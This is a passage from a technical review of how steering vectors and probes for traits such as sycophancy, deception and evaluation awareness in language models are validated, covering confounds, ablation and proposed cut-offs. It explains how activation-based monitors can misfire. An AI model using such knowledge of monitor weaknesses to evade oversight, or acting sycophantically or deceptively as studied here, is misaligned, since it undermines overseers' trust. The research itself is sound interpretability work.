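The measure of steering success matters more. Bas and Novak used the trait score after steering, but steerability is the change in that score that steering causes. A chat model that already sounds agreeable can score high on agreeableness even when the vector has no effect. A researcher would need to subtract the model's unsteered score for each behaviour to correct for this.

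In free text, trait scores typically rose, peaked and then fell as Bas and Novak increased the steering coefficient, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when they prompted the model to show the behaviour instead. Comparing two answer logits can't reveal this loss of coherence and relevance.

Averaging trait scores over a fixed range of coefficients could put longer vectors at a disadvantage. Suppose the text breaks down once the activations have moved 40 units. A vector with a norm of 4 reaches that point at a coefficient of 10, but one with a norm of 8 reaches it at 5. If the coefficients run from 1 to 20, the longer vector produces broken text over more of the range and may score lower. In multiple-choice tests with small multipliers, the extra length would instead make the trait look more steerable.

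Finally, the 50 behaviours varied much more than those in the multiple-choice studies, ranging from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. Steered answers averaged 90.8 for personality traits but 51.4 for public figures. Prompting the same model to imitate public figures gave an average of 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

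If that is right, public figures could have well-separated activations but still steer poorly. Separation might then predict steering within each type of behaviour but not across all 50. The category averages need some caution because the paper also reports that characters such as pirates reached higher peak scores than personality traits, yet characters average 67.1 and personality traits 90.8.

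A direct test could use the same 50 behaviours but measure *d*′ on held-out activations and rescale all the vectors to the same length. The researcher would then steer free-text answers and record how far the trait score rises above its unsteered level before coherence falls below a fixed limit. A positive correlation between *d*′ and this rise would show that separation predicts steering in ordinary text even when the vectors have equal length.

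## When strong scores come from something other than the trait

The positive and negative examples may differ in something other than the trait, such as length, warmth or topic. Contrast, vector norm and probe accuracy can't separate the trait from these confounds. Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal the problem if those examples contain the same confounds.

### How confounds add up

Suppose a researcher compares sycophantic responses with honest ones, and the sycophantic ones are also longer and warmer. Sycophancy shifts the activations by 3 units, the extra length by 6 and the extra warmth by 2, in three perpendicular directions. The difference of means adds the three shifts:

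*v* = 3*s* + 6*l* + 2*w*

*s*, *l* and *w* are unit vectors for sycophancy, length and warmth. The norm of *v* is √(9 + 36 + 4) = 7. The table compares this dataset with one in which the responses differ only in sycophancy. Both are assumed to have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and enough examples to ignore sampling noise.

| | Sycophancy only | Sycophancy, length and warmth |
|---|---|---|
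| Contrast and vector norm | 3 | 7 |
| *d*′ | 3 | 7 |
| Best held-out accuracy | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Cosine with the sycophancy direction | 1 | 0.43 |

The confounds improve every score but make the direction much worse. Its cosine with the length direction is 0.86, so it mainly measures length. If the average honest response projects to 0 and the average sycophantic one to 7, a natural cut-off for a monitor is 3.5. The monitor would then flag a long, cool, honest response, which projects to 5.1, and miss a short, cool, flattering one, which projects to 1.3.

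Each confound contributes in proportion to its average difference between the two sets. If each extra word shifts the activations by 0.06 units and the sycophantic responses average 100 more words, length contributes 6 units. If both sets have the same average length, length contributes nothing, even if individual responses vary widely in length.

### Common confounds

#### The wording of the prompts

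Prompts that elicit opposite behaviour often differ in other ways too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for formality, where one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other asks for a text to a friend about the quarter. The resulting vector could reflect the difference between emails and texts, or between colleagues and friends, as well as formality.

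Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how wording affects directions for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, which gave 36 combinations, and kept the task text the same across them. Across ten models, two directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different combinations had a cosine of 0.37. A direction can therefore stay almost the same when the tasks change and still depend heavily on the wording used to present them.

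The usual test set for these directions is confounded because its "test" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "ordinary use" examples are real user requests. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts, not activations, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993 by relying on words such as "choice".

Noël also took another group's activation pairs and randomly swapped the positive and negative activations within them. The resulting directions had no consistent meaning, but on average they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four models. The score uses the best layer and counts an AUROC below 0.5 as favourably as one equally far above it, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

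The choice of prompt matters for deception probes too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance among 2,000 probes, while the layer explained 2.7% and the training dataset 2.5%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on labels for whether a model had been told to be honest or deceptive, rather than whether it actually lied, did not consistently rank the model's lies above its truthful answers.

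*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built directions for 388 traits, using several pairs of fictional characters for each trait, with one character in each pair high in the trait and the other low. Directions built from different pairs had a median correlation of 0.595 when they were for the same trait, compared with 0.003 when they were for different traits. This is good evidence of a shared signal that wording does not fully explain, although the prompts also named the trait, so some of the agreement may come from that word.

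#### Response length

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, found a rank correlation of 0.178 between length and sycophancy score across 1,200 responses. The correlation was 0.548 among responses to pressure from an authority, but −0.163 among responses to users seeking praise, where the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive.

Many researchers use judges' scores of responses to choose their positive and negative examples. If the judge favours long responses, or if flattery takes more words, the two sets will differ in length. Prompts can also differ in length. On a set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to study refusal, Noël found that length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.799.

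#### Refusals

A refusal differs from an ordinary answer in wording, length and tone, so a direction can reflect refusal if one of the two sets of responses being compared contains more refusals than the other. For example, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studies hallucination by contrasting made-up answers about nonexistent things with refusals. A direction that separates these sets could represent invention, refusal or both.

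Refusals can also be mistaken for the trait. To study when a model gives up a correct answer, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight models trivia questions and then objected to their answers. A judge marked some responses as abandoning the answer without offering another, but between 50% and 99% of these, depending on the model, were objections to the user's premise. For instance, when the user said that the model's friends disagreed, the model might reply that it had no friends. A sycophancy score that counted such replies would partly measure how models respond to false premises.

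#### Answer letters and yes/no

In multiple-choice data, the answer that shows the trait may more often be "A" or "Yes", which adds the difference between the answer tokens to the trait direction. Randomly assigning the letters largely removes this difference, but Tan and colleagues still found a bias towards certain answer tokens when they steered.

The answer letter that was easier to steer towards varied between datasets, but steering generally worked better when the answer matching the trait was "Yes". In some datasets, these factors explained much of the variation in steering between questions.

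An average can hide this. If steering raises the logit gap by 4 when the matching answer is "B" but lowers it by 2 when the matching answer is "A", the average effect is +1. The behaviour then seems mildly steerable, although steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half of the questions. Reporting results separately for each letter would reveal the problem.

#### Traits that occur together

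Prompts for one trait often elicit others. For example, a prompt for agreeableness may also produce calm and conscientious answers. The three-part example applies here too, with related traits in place of length and warmth.

Studies disagree about how much trait vectors overlap. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.09 between vectors for the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B. But an average close to zero can result from large positive and negative values cancelling out. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found substantial overlap between some pairs, such as agreeableness and openness.

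The choice of traits may explain some of the disagreement. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares sets of trait vectors by their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they span. The effective rank was 97% to 99% of the maximum for two established personality frameworks but 85% for a less systematic collection of traits.

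Vectors that barely overlap can still affect the same behaviour. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered two models towards and away from each Big Five trait, and had GPT-4o-mini score all five traits from 1 to 5. They then repeated this with vectors made exactly perpendicular. The table gives the differences in Llama-3-8B's scores between steering towards each trait and steering away from it.

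| Trait steered | Change in that trait, original vectors | Largest change in another trait | Change in that trait, perpendicular vectors | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
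| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Steering changed another trait about as much as the intended one, and making the vectors perpendicular hardly helped. This may be because later layers link the traits even if their vectors don't overlap at the layer where the researchers steer. A generally pleasant or unpleasant tone may also have influenced all of the judge's scores. But *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering one trait had negligible effects on the others, so these side effects may not occur with every method and model.

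### Correlation with behaviour across prompts and within one prompt

Researchers also validate a direction by checking whether a higher projection predicts stronger expression of the trait. Anthropic found that projections taken before a response predict the trait in that response. It tested this using system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, each combined with several questions. Its announcement gives no correlation coefficients.

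Pooling responses from different system prompts can produce a high correlation between the projection and the trait score even if the projection only reflects the instruction. Instructing the model to give evil answers may raise both, even if the projection doesn't predict which individual answers will be evil. To test for this, we can calculate the correlation within prompts by subtracting each prompt's average projection and average trait score from the values for its own responses, then correlating what remains.

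Suppose differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in both the projections and the trait scores, and the prompt averages correlate perfectly. The overall correlation is then

*r* = 0.8 + 0.2 × *r* within prompts

Even if the correlation within prompts is zero, the overall correlation is still 0.8. A monitor like this could detect that someone had replaced the system prompt with a malicious one. But it would not help the developer of a product with a single fixed system prompt find out which conversations are going wrong.

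The correlation within prompts can be lower than the correlation across prompts even when the direction isn't confounded. Trait scores vary less within one prompt than across many, so the judge's errors make up more of the variation. The correlation within prompts is still the relevant one for monitoring under a fixed prompt, so researchers should report both.

### Checks for confounds

#### Matched pairs

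The most direct remedy is to compare examples that are alike in everything except the trait. Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions on which a model sometimes kept its correct answer and sometimes switched to a wrong one. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for keeping the answer from the average for switching, then averaged these differences across questions. Without this step, the direction might separate hard questions from easy ones, because a model may give up its answer more readily when the question is hard.

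The direction was tested on each question after being computed without that question. Its AUROC was 0.778 in Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.617 in the 3-billion-parameter version.

Matching controls only for the properties the researcher matches. Aamir and Bin Adil tested each question with four kinds of objection, such as simple doubt or an appeal to an expert. Under their settings, a model always responds to the same objection in the same way, so the two outcomes for a question, keeping the answer and changing it, always followed differently worded objections. They found a sign that this wording mattered. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) separated the outcomes better than their individual chance thresholds. They argue that this layer is too early to represent a coming change of answer.

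A stricter design would sample many responses to the same prompt and compare those that show the trait with those that don't. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar idea for testing, placing true and false answers under the same persona prompt. Using the same prompt removes differences in prompt wording but not in response length. Length can be matched too, but if praise makes responses longer, the matched flattering responses will be unusually brief and may not represent the trait well.

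#### New prompt formats

As with probes, testing a direction on a new prompt format can show that it depends on the original template, but the test can't detect a confound that always accompanies the trait, as warmth may accompany flattery.

Tan and colleagues added instructions to their test prompts and compared each behaviour's steerability with and without them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 in Llama 2-7B-Chat and 0.69 in the Qwen model, so behaviours that steered well without the instructions tended to steer well with them. But the questions were still multiple-choice, so biases towards particular letters could have carried over too, and testing in free text would be more demanding.

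One new format is not enough for a firm conclusion. Noël estimates that comparing evaluation awareness between models requires about nine different prompt pairs, even under generous assumptions, and that adding more test questions barely helps.

#### Cosine with a suspected confound

If we suspect a confound, we can compute a direction for it and compare it with the trait's direction. *No Training Wheels* (2025) builds such directions by comparing examples from the same class that differ in the confound. If the trait is sycophancy and the suspected confound is length, we could subtract the average activation of short honest responses from that of long honest ones, using only honest responses to keep sycophancy out of the comparison.

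A high cosine between a trait's direction and the direction for a more general property is a warning that the first may not be specific to the trait. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a direction separating two kinds of failure in a medical model had a cosine of 0.86 with the direction separating incorrect from correct answers, even though the comparison between failures used no correct answers. The direction seemed specific to one kind of failure but mostly tracked correctness in general.

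A low cosine is less informative, because sampling noise reduces it. In the earlier calculation with 100 examples per class, two estimates of the same direction from separate data would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

#### Removing the confound's component

If *g* is the confound's direction, scaled to length one, we can remove its component from the trait direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*g*)*g*

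In the sycophancy example, removing length leaves 3*s* + 2*w*. This vector is cleaner, because its cosine with the sycophancy direction rises from 0.43 to 0.83, but it has lower contrast, because its norm falls from 7 to 3.6.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested the effect of a confound by building vectors for ten concepts twice, first from balanced data and then from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The skewed data reduced the steering score of a variant of the difference of means from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583. A confound can therefore directly damage steering, and removing it can repair the damage if the researcher knows what it is.

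Removing a confound's direction can also remove part of the trait. If the trait and confound directions have a cosine of 0.8, the remaining trait vector is only 60% as long as the original. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that making all its trait vectors perpendicular substantially weakened steering, so it did this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Bhandari and colleagues found that the text also became less fluent.

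#### Steering and ablation

Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce the trait, but a confounded direction can also pass this test. The confounded vector in the sycophancy example still contains 3 units of sycophancy, so adding it may well make the model more sycophantic. Researchers should therefore also score the steered text for the suspected confounds, and check whether steering along the length or warmth direction alone has the same effect.

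Ablation removes the direction from the activations instead of adding more of it. Each activation *a* becomes

*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*u*)*u*

where *u* is the trait direction scaled to length one. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the two tests as complementary, with ablation providing evidence that a direction is necessary for the behaviour. If the trait becomes less common, the model was probably using information along the direction.

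Aamir and Bin Adil ablated their direction at every layer of three models and counted how often the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the direction reduced switching from 17.8% to 13.0%, so the direction accounts for about a quarter of the behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that directions with a higher AUROC have more causal effect, but three models are too few to establish this, and the results for the two Qwen models are not clearly different. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the direction may represent changing an answer in general rather than giving in to the user. Checking whether ablation also stops the model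 from correcting its wrong answers would help distinguish the two.

A failed ablation also doesn't rule out a linear direction for the trait. In the sycophancy example, a short, cool, flattering response shifts the activations by 3 units, only along the sycophancy direction. Ablating the confounded direction would leave about 82% of that shift, so the model might keep flattering even though it represents sycophancy linearly.

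### Accurate detection without control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* measured the angle between the direction that best detected a behaviour and the one that best controlled it. The angle was close to 0° for output format but about 83° for hallucination. At 83°, a step along the detecting direction would move the activations only about 12% of that distance along the controlling one.

The medical study found a similar gap between classifier results and steering results. Removing three directions from the activations reduced a classifier's accuracy on its own training data from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. But steering with the three directions did not reliably change the model's answers. The classifier relied on these directions, but that doesn't show that the model used them to write its answers.

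In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher compared detection, steering and ablation for refusal and sycophancy, using directions found by a difference of means and by a logistic probe. Steering worked in every case, but ablation often did not. For refusal in Gemma-2, ablating the probe direction reduced the behaviour, while ablating the difference of means raised it by 3 percentage points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the difference of means worked, but ablating the probe direction had no effect.

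The post attributes the Gemma-2 failure to a confound that also varied within each class. Removing the direction of greatest within-class variation before recomputing the difference of means changed the effect of ablation from +3 to −17 percentage points, which fits that explanation. The results are preliminary, and the post is inconsistent in places. It gives a held-out AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but its table lists 0.49 for one. Ablation can also fail because later layers rebuild the signal, so a failed ablation is not enough to show that a confound is present.

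## Why contrast can be low

Contrast can be low because the trait is too complex for one direction, but refusals, a badly chosen layer and mislabelled responses can also lower it. Some of these problems reduce the contrast itself, while others lower only *d*′, by increasing the spread. Having too few examples would not explain low contrast on the training data, because sampling noise lengthens the vector.

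Raw contrast has no natural scale, so "low" here means low compared with other traits at the same layer of the same model.

### How complexity lowers contrast

A trait may be several behaviours under one name. Sycophancy, for example, could include praising bad work, giving up a correct answer and agreeing with a user's politics. Suppose a trait has *k* equally common forms, each form shifts the activations by a distance *L*, and the directions of any two forms have a cosine of *c*. The contrast is then

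*L* √((1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/*k*)

If a trait has four perpendicular forms, its contrast is half the size of the shift in each response. A trait that shifts every response by 8 units would have a contrast of only 4, and its vector would have a cosine of 0.5 with each form.

The same formula applies if the trait has one form but its direction depends on the context, with *k* as the number of contexts. Flattering a novelist and flattering a surgeon might shift the activations in different directions, even though a reader would call both sycophancy.

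The trait may also follow a curve, so that activations change direction as the trait gets stronger. Gentle curvature has little effect on contrast. If the path from negative to positive is a quarter circle, the straight line between its ends is 90% as long as the path, and for a half circle it is 64%. Contrast falls much further if the path turns back on itself. Suppose the trait is misjudged confidence, where positive responses claim too much or too little and negative ones fall in between. The two averages could coincide, giving a contrast of zero, even though two cut-offs would separate the classes perfectly.

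A curved trait can still look linear over short distances. The theory of persona vectors by Ma and colleagues assumes that a small shift changes the trait score in proportion to the distance moved along the trait direction, with an error no larger than a constant times the square of the shift's length. Most smooth curves satisfy this assumption, so steering can work for small shifts even if the trait curves over the full distance between its positive and negative activations.

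### Braun's argument for complexity

Braun treats steering as a search for a function that turns a representation of the negative behaviour into one of the positive behaviour and leaves everything else unchanged. Adding a vector is a very simple function, because it moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. It should work well if the pair differences have similar lengths and directions. For hard-to-steer behaviours, the pair differences had similar lengths but different directions, so Braun concludes that these behaviours need a more flexible function than adding a single vector.

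The disagreement seems too large for a handful of distinct forms to explain. In the least steerable behaviours, the average pair difference was more than four times as long as the vector. If perpendicular forms were the only cause, a ratio of 4 would require 16 of them. Two forms in nearly opposite directions would also produce that ratio. Unless such forms exist, much of the disagreement probably comes from questions differing in ways unrelated to the trait.

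#### Seven kinds of prompt

Braun also tested whether better prompts would make the difficult behaviours steerable. The prompts covered all seven combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction and worked examples. When a prompt had no filled-in answer, Braun recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, just before the model would answer.

The resulting vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions:

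| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| All seven kinds of prompt | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The four kinds with a filled-in answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| The three kinds without one | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| The three kinds with a filled-in answer and added text | 0.61 to 0.86 |

The lowest values must come from comparing a prompt with a filled-in answer to one without. Braun suggests that choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations, so these vectors may differ partly because they come from different points in the task.

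Braun predicted in advance that if better prompts produced reliable steering vectors, one direction would be enough for these behaviours. If all the prompts gave similar, unreliable and correlated results, the cause would probably be how the model represents the behaviour. The results fitted the second prediction, because no kind of prompt clearly steered better and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Braun infers that better training data probably can't solve the problem.

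This is good evidence that the wording of the prompts was not the main cause. It is weaker evidence for complexity, because all seven kinds of prompt used the same questions, answer labels, model and layer. Doubtful labels and the varied question sets discussed earlier would lower the contrast with every prompt. In the set on manipulating people, for example, one question is whether the model would say that it will communicate its true motives even if this hinders its goals. "No" counts as willingness to manipulate, but a model might also answer "No" because it doesn't claim to have motives.

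Braun and colleagues make a more cautious claim in the shorter paper than the one in the thesis. They say that the behaviour may lack a consistent linear direction, or that the training data may not produce activation differences that reveal one.

The results for individual questions also give some support to complexity as an explanation. Success on individual questions correlated much less consistently between kinds of prompt than success on whole behaviours did, and some of the correlations were negative. Different vectors worked on different questions, which suggests that the main problem was not a fixed set of faulty test questions, since those should have resisted every vector. We would expect this pattern if each vector captured a different part of a complex behaviour, but also if the vectors had picked up different confounds from their prompts.

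### Directions that change with the persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides more direct evidence that context matters. Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model acts as its default assistant. In this study, prompting the model to adopt various personas materially changed the direction extracted for a trait such as assertiveness. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes worked.

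If these directions differ enough, pooling examples from several personas would lower contrast, as in the formula for several contexts. Each persona could still have its own clean direction, in which case the usual vector would be accurate for the default assistant but unreliable for the others.

Prompt wording could account for some of the difference. Noël found that rewording a prompt can substantially change the direction for evaluation awareness even when the task stays the same. To attribute the difference to the persona, we would need to show that directions differ more between personas than between two descriptions of the same persona.

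A vector can be useful even if it misses part of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds persona vectors informative at different stages of a model's training, but describes them as summarizing a representation rather than fully explaining the mechanism behind it.

### Evidence from intrinsic dimension and artificial data

If complexity were the usual reason for poor steering, pair differences for the least steerable traits should span more dimensions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* allows a rough check by estimating the intrinsic dimension of pair differences from each one's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

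The result gives little support to the complexity explanation, which predicts a negative correlation between intrinsic dimension and steerability. Across all datasets, the Pearson correlation was weakly positive in every model. It was close to zero when Bhattarai and Alhanai combined all the models and compared datasets at the same layer. The main exception was the persona datasets, which are the most relevant here and showed a negative correlation.

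Bhattarai and Alhanai's experiment with artificial activations suggests that intrinsic dimension is a poor measure of a trait's complexity, because pair differences can fill many dimensions even when the trait needs only one. Every artificial trait had exactly one true direction, yet intrinsic dimension rose with the number of active noise features (rank correlation 0.37).

The same experiment shows that SNR can be low even when a trait is perfectly linear. SNR closely tracked how accurately the difference of means recovered the true direction, so a low SNR usually meant that the difference of means had missed a direction that existed. The experiment can't show how often this happens in real models, because it assumes that each trait has one true linear direction, which is the point in dispute.

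### Ordinary causes of low contrast

The table compares complexity with several ordinary problems, changing one thing in each row. It uses an invented trait that shifts activations by 4 units, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and enough examples to ignore sampling noise.

| Cause | Contrast | *d*′ | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The trait has four perpendicular forms | 2 | 2 | 0.5 with each form |
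| Half the positive responses lack the trait, or half the negative ones show it | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 20% of the labels on each side are wrong | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| The trait affects only a quarter of the tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Topics add a standard deviation of 3 along the trait direction | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |

In this example, the ordinary problems lower *d*′ more than complexity does. They also leave the direction intact, so a vector with a low *d*′ may still steer well.

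#### The model refuses to show the trait

If a model refuses to act out a trait, many of its "positive" responses will lack the trait, which lowers the contrast. But refusals differ from ordinary answers, so they add their own component to the vector. Suppose half the positive responses in the example are refusals, which shift the activations by 6 units at right angles to the trait. The difference of means is then (2, 3). Its contrast is 3.6, almost as high as the original 4, but its cosine with the trait is only 0.55. Contrast alone may therefore not reveal the refusals. The share of positive responses that pass the judge's filter is a better sign, and reading a sample of the responses will usually show whether the model is refusing.

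In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. When they tried to extract a direction for "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to produce positive examples, so they had no positive activations to average. They instead computed the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model that did produce such examples. The variant's positive responses averaged 56 out of 100 for evil, and its negative responses averaged 4.

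Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to as much as 62. A usable direction therefore existed, and the standard extraction had failed because the model refused. But the effect was very uneven. The scores had a standard deviation of 44, close to the maximum of about 49 possible with that average, so most responses must have been near one extreme or the other. In some responses, the model returned to refusing while reasoning about its answer. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the effect may not be specific to evil.

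#### The model already shows the trait

A chat model may be empathetic or conscientious without any instruction. If its ordinary responses are the negative examples, they will show the trait too, and their contrast with the positive examples will be low. Instructing the model to show the opposite behaviour in the negative examples reduces this problem, but only to the extent that the model complies.

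Zeng and colleagues found that strong defaults were common. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering raised the score by no more than 10 points. Of the 53 traits, 24 were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, including all nine task-related traits, such as curiosity and resourcefulness. Sycophancy and hallucination were not natural, and steering strengthened them more than it strengthened most other traits. A strong default is therefore more likely to explain low contrast for empathy than for sycophancy.

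The study measured judge scores, not contrast, so it shows how common these defaults are but not how much they lower contrast. A trait that already scores above 90 can't rise by more than 10 points, so a small gain from steering doesn't mean the vector is poor.

A method that Ma and colleagues designed for measuring personality can help identify a default trait. They record activations under a neutral prompt as well as the positive and negative ones, and calculate where the neutral average lies between the other two:

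coefficient = (*m*₀ − *m*₋)·*v*/‖*v*‖²

Here *m*₀ is the mean neutral activation. A coefficient of 0 means the neutral responses match the negative ones along the trait direction, and 1 means they match the positive ones. If the contrast is 8 and the coefficient is 0.9, the model's ordinary responses are only 0.8 units from the positive ones, so using them as the negative set would remove most of the contrast along this direction.

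#### The layer or token position is wrong

The model may not represent the trait until a layer after the one recorded, or may represent it most clearly at a different token. Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B but at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so a good layer for one model may be a poor choice for another. If the choice of layer or token is the problem, *d*′ should be clearly higher at another one.

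#### Irrelevant tokens dilute the trait

Karny and colleagues, like many researchers, average the activations over every token in a response. This works well for a trait that affects the whole response, such as a formal tone, but flattery might appear only in the opening sentence. If flattery shifts 20 tokens by 10 units and leaves the other 180 unchanged, the average shifts by only 1 unit. In a 50-token response with the same 20 flattering tokens, the average would shift by 4 units, so differences in response length would also add to the spread.

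Plotting the projection token by token can show whether the trait appears in only a short stretch of the response, because the projection will be high there and low elsewhere. We could then recompute the vector from that stretch. But if the trait is flattery and the stretch is always the opening, the new vector may reflect stock phrases such as "Great question" more than flattery in general.

#### Varied topics increase the spread

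Questions about grief and tax may produce activations far apart along the trait direction, even when neither response shows the trait. If the topics are balanced between the two sides, this spread lowers *d*′ but not the contrast.

To check for this, we can subtract each question's average activation from the activations of its responses and recalculate *d*′. In the last row of the table, this would raise *d*′ from 1.3 to about 4 if each question has many responses. The direction may then be suitable for steering, even though a monitor with one fixed cut-off would still work badly.

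#### Some responses have the wrong label

Random labelling errors shorten the vector without changing its direction. Systematic errors are more harmful. A judge that detects only blatant flattery will label subtle flattery as negative, so the vector will mainly represent the blatant kind.

Mislabelled responses can show up as a second cluster of projections within one class, close to the centre of the other class. A second judge or a human reader can check those responses. We can also replace the single cut-off of 50 with stricter ones, such as keeping only positive responses that score above 80 and negative ones below 20. This will probably raise contrast even if the original labels were right, because it selects more extreme responses.

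### Tests that separate the explanations

#### Eliciting the trait again

The most direct test is to collect new responses with different prompts and questions, and read enough of them to confirm that they show the trait. If *d*′ on held-out data is much higher with the new examples, the original prompts and questions probably elicited the trait poorly. If *d*′ stays low across several independent sets, complexity becomes a more plausible explanation. Braun's comparison is a partial test because it changed the prompts but not the questions.

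We should score the old and new vectors on the same held-out responses. Otherwise, a more forceful instruction could raise the new vector's score just by adding the same text to every positive example.

The model that writes the new prompts doesn't need to be especially capable. *PERSONA* extracted vectors for Llama-3-8B using prompts from several models, and reports that steering still worked well when a small open model wrote the prompts. But Braun's results show that vectors can steer equally well and still point in different directions, so the vectors themselves are worth comparing too.

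#### Sweeping layers and token positions

One pass through the model provides the activations at every layer and token, so comparing layers and positions requires no new responses. A clear peak in held-out *d*′ at another layer or position suggests that the original choice was wrong. If *d*′ is low everywhere, that choice is not the cause, but bad labels, refusals or a strong default still could be, because they affect all layers. As with probes, the final score should come from examples not used to choose the layer.

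#### Comparing directions for subgroups

To test whether a trait has several forms or depends on context, we can divide the examples into groups, such as types of flattery or personas, and compute a direction for each. A low cosine between two groups isn't enough to show that their true directions differ, because sampling noise also lowers it. We therefore need to split each group into two random halves and compare the halves with each other. If the halves are the same size throughout, the cosine between the true directions is roughly

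(cosine between halves of different groups) / √(*r*₁*r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the cosines between the two halves of each group.

For example, suppose directions computed from two halves of the same group have a cosine of 0.8, and directions computed from halves of different groups have a cosine of 0.2. The estimated cosine between the true directions is then 0.25, which is strong evidence that the groups differ. If the same-group cosine were 0.2 as well, the estimate would be 1, and noise could explain the whole difference between the measured directions.

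This test can also show how much of the low contrast is due to complexity. If four equally common groups have shifts of equal size, with a cosine of 0.25 between any two shifts, the earlier formula gives a pooled contrast that is 66% of the contrast within each group. If contrast is also low within the groups, something else must be wrong as well.

We should choose the groups before looking at the activations, because an algorithm that clusters the pair differences will find groups with different directions even in pure noise. The groups should also be alike in length, tone and other likely confounds, or their directions may differ for those reasons.

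#### Comparing linear and non-linear probes

We can also fit a linear probe and a small neural network to the same activations and compare their accuracy on held-out questions and prompts. If the linear probe is accurate, a good separating direction exists, even if the difference of means misses it. If only the neural network is accurate, the classes differ in a way that no single linear boundary captures. If neither is accurate, the likely causes include wrong labels, the wrong layer and too few examples. Braun found separation along the probe and LDA directions in the training data, so that result can't replace this test.

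A non-linear probe needs particular care because it may compute the trait from other information in the activations. Suppose a model has to choose between "A" and "B", one of which is the flattering answer. At some layer, the activations may record which letter the model chose and, separately, which letter is flattering. The response is sycophantic when the two match. If all four combinations are equally common, the activations for sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses have the same average, so the contrast is zero and no linear boundary can label more than 75% of them correctly. A small neural network could reach 100% by comparing the two letters.

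That result could mean that the model represents sycophancy non-linearly. It could also mean that the model hasn't yet compared the letters at that layer, and the probe is comparing them instead. Testing a linear probe at later layers would help to distinguish these cases. If its held-out accuracy rises sharply at a later layer, the model probably compares the letters there, and contrast was low at the earlier layer because the model hadn't yet compared them.

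## Which cut-offs have been proposed and how far they hold

Nobody appears to have published a calibrated set of cut-offs for contrast, vector norm and probe accuracy, meaning the values above which a trait direction usually works. Several toolkits calculate these scores, but only to rank layers or vectors. The existing cut-offs apply to other quantities, and only one has been tested on models that weren't used to set it.

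### How toolkits choose a direction

By default, ewernn's toolkit *traitinterp* sets aside 10% of the examples. On these it calculates accuracy and effect size, and checks that the positive examples score higher than the negative ones. The effect size is probably Cohen's *d*, which the toolkit uses elsewhere and which is essentially *d*′ with its sign kept. None of these scores has a pass mark. To choose a vector, the toolkit uses the first of these that is available:

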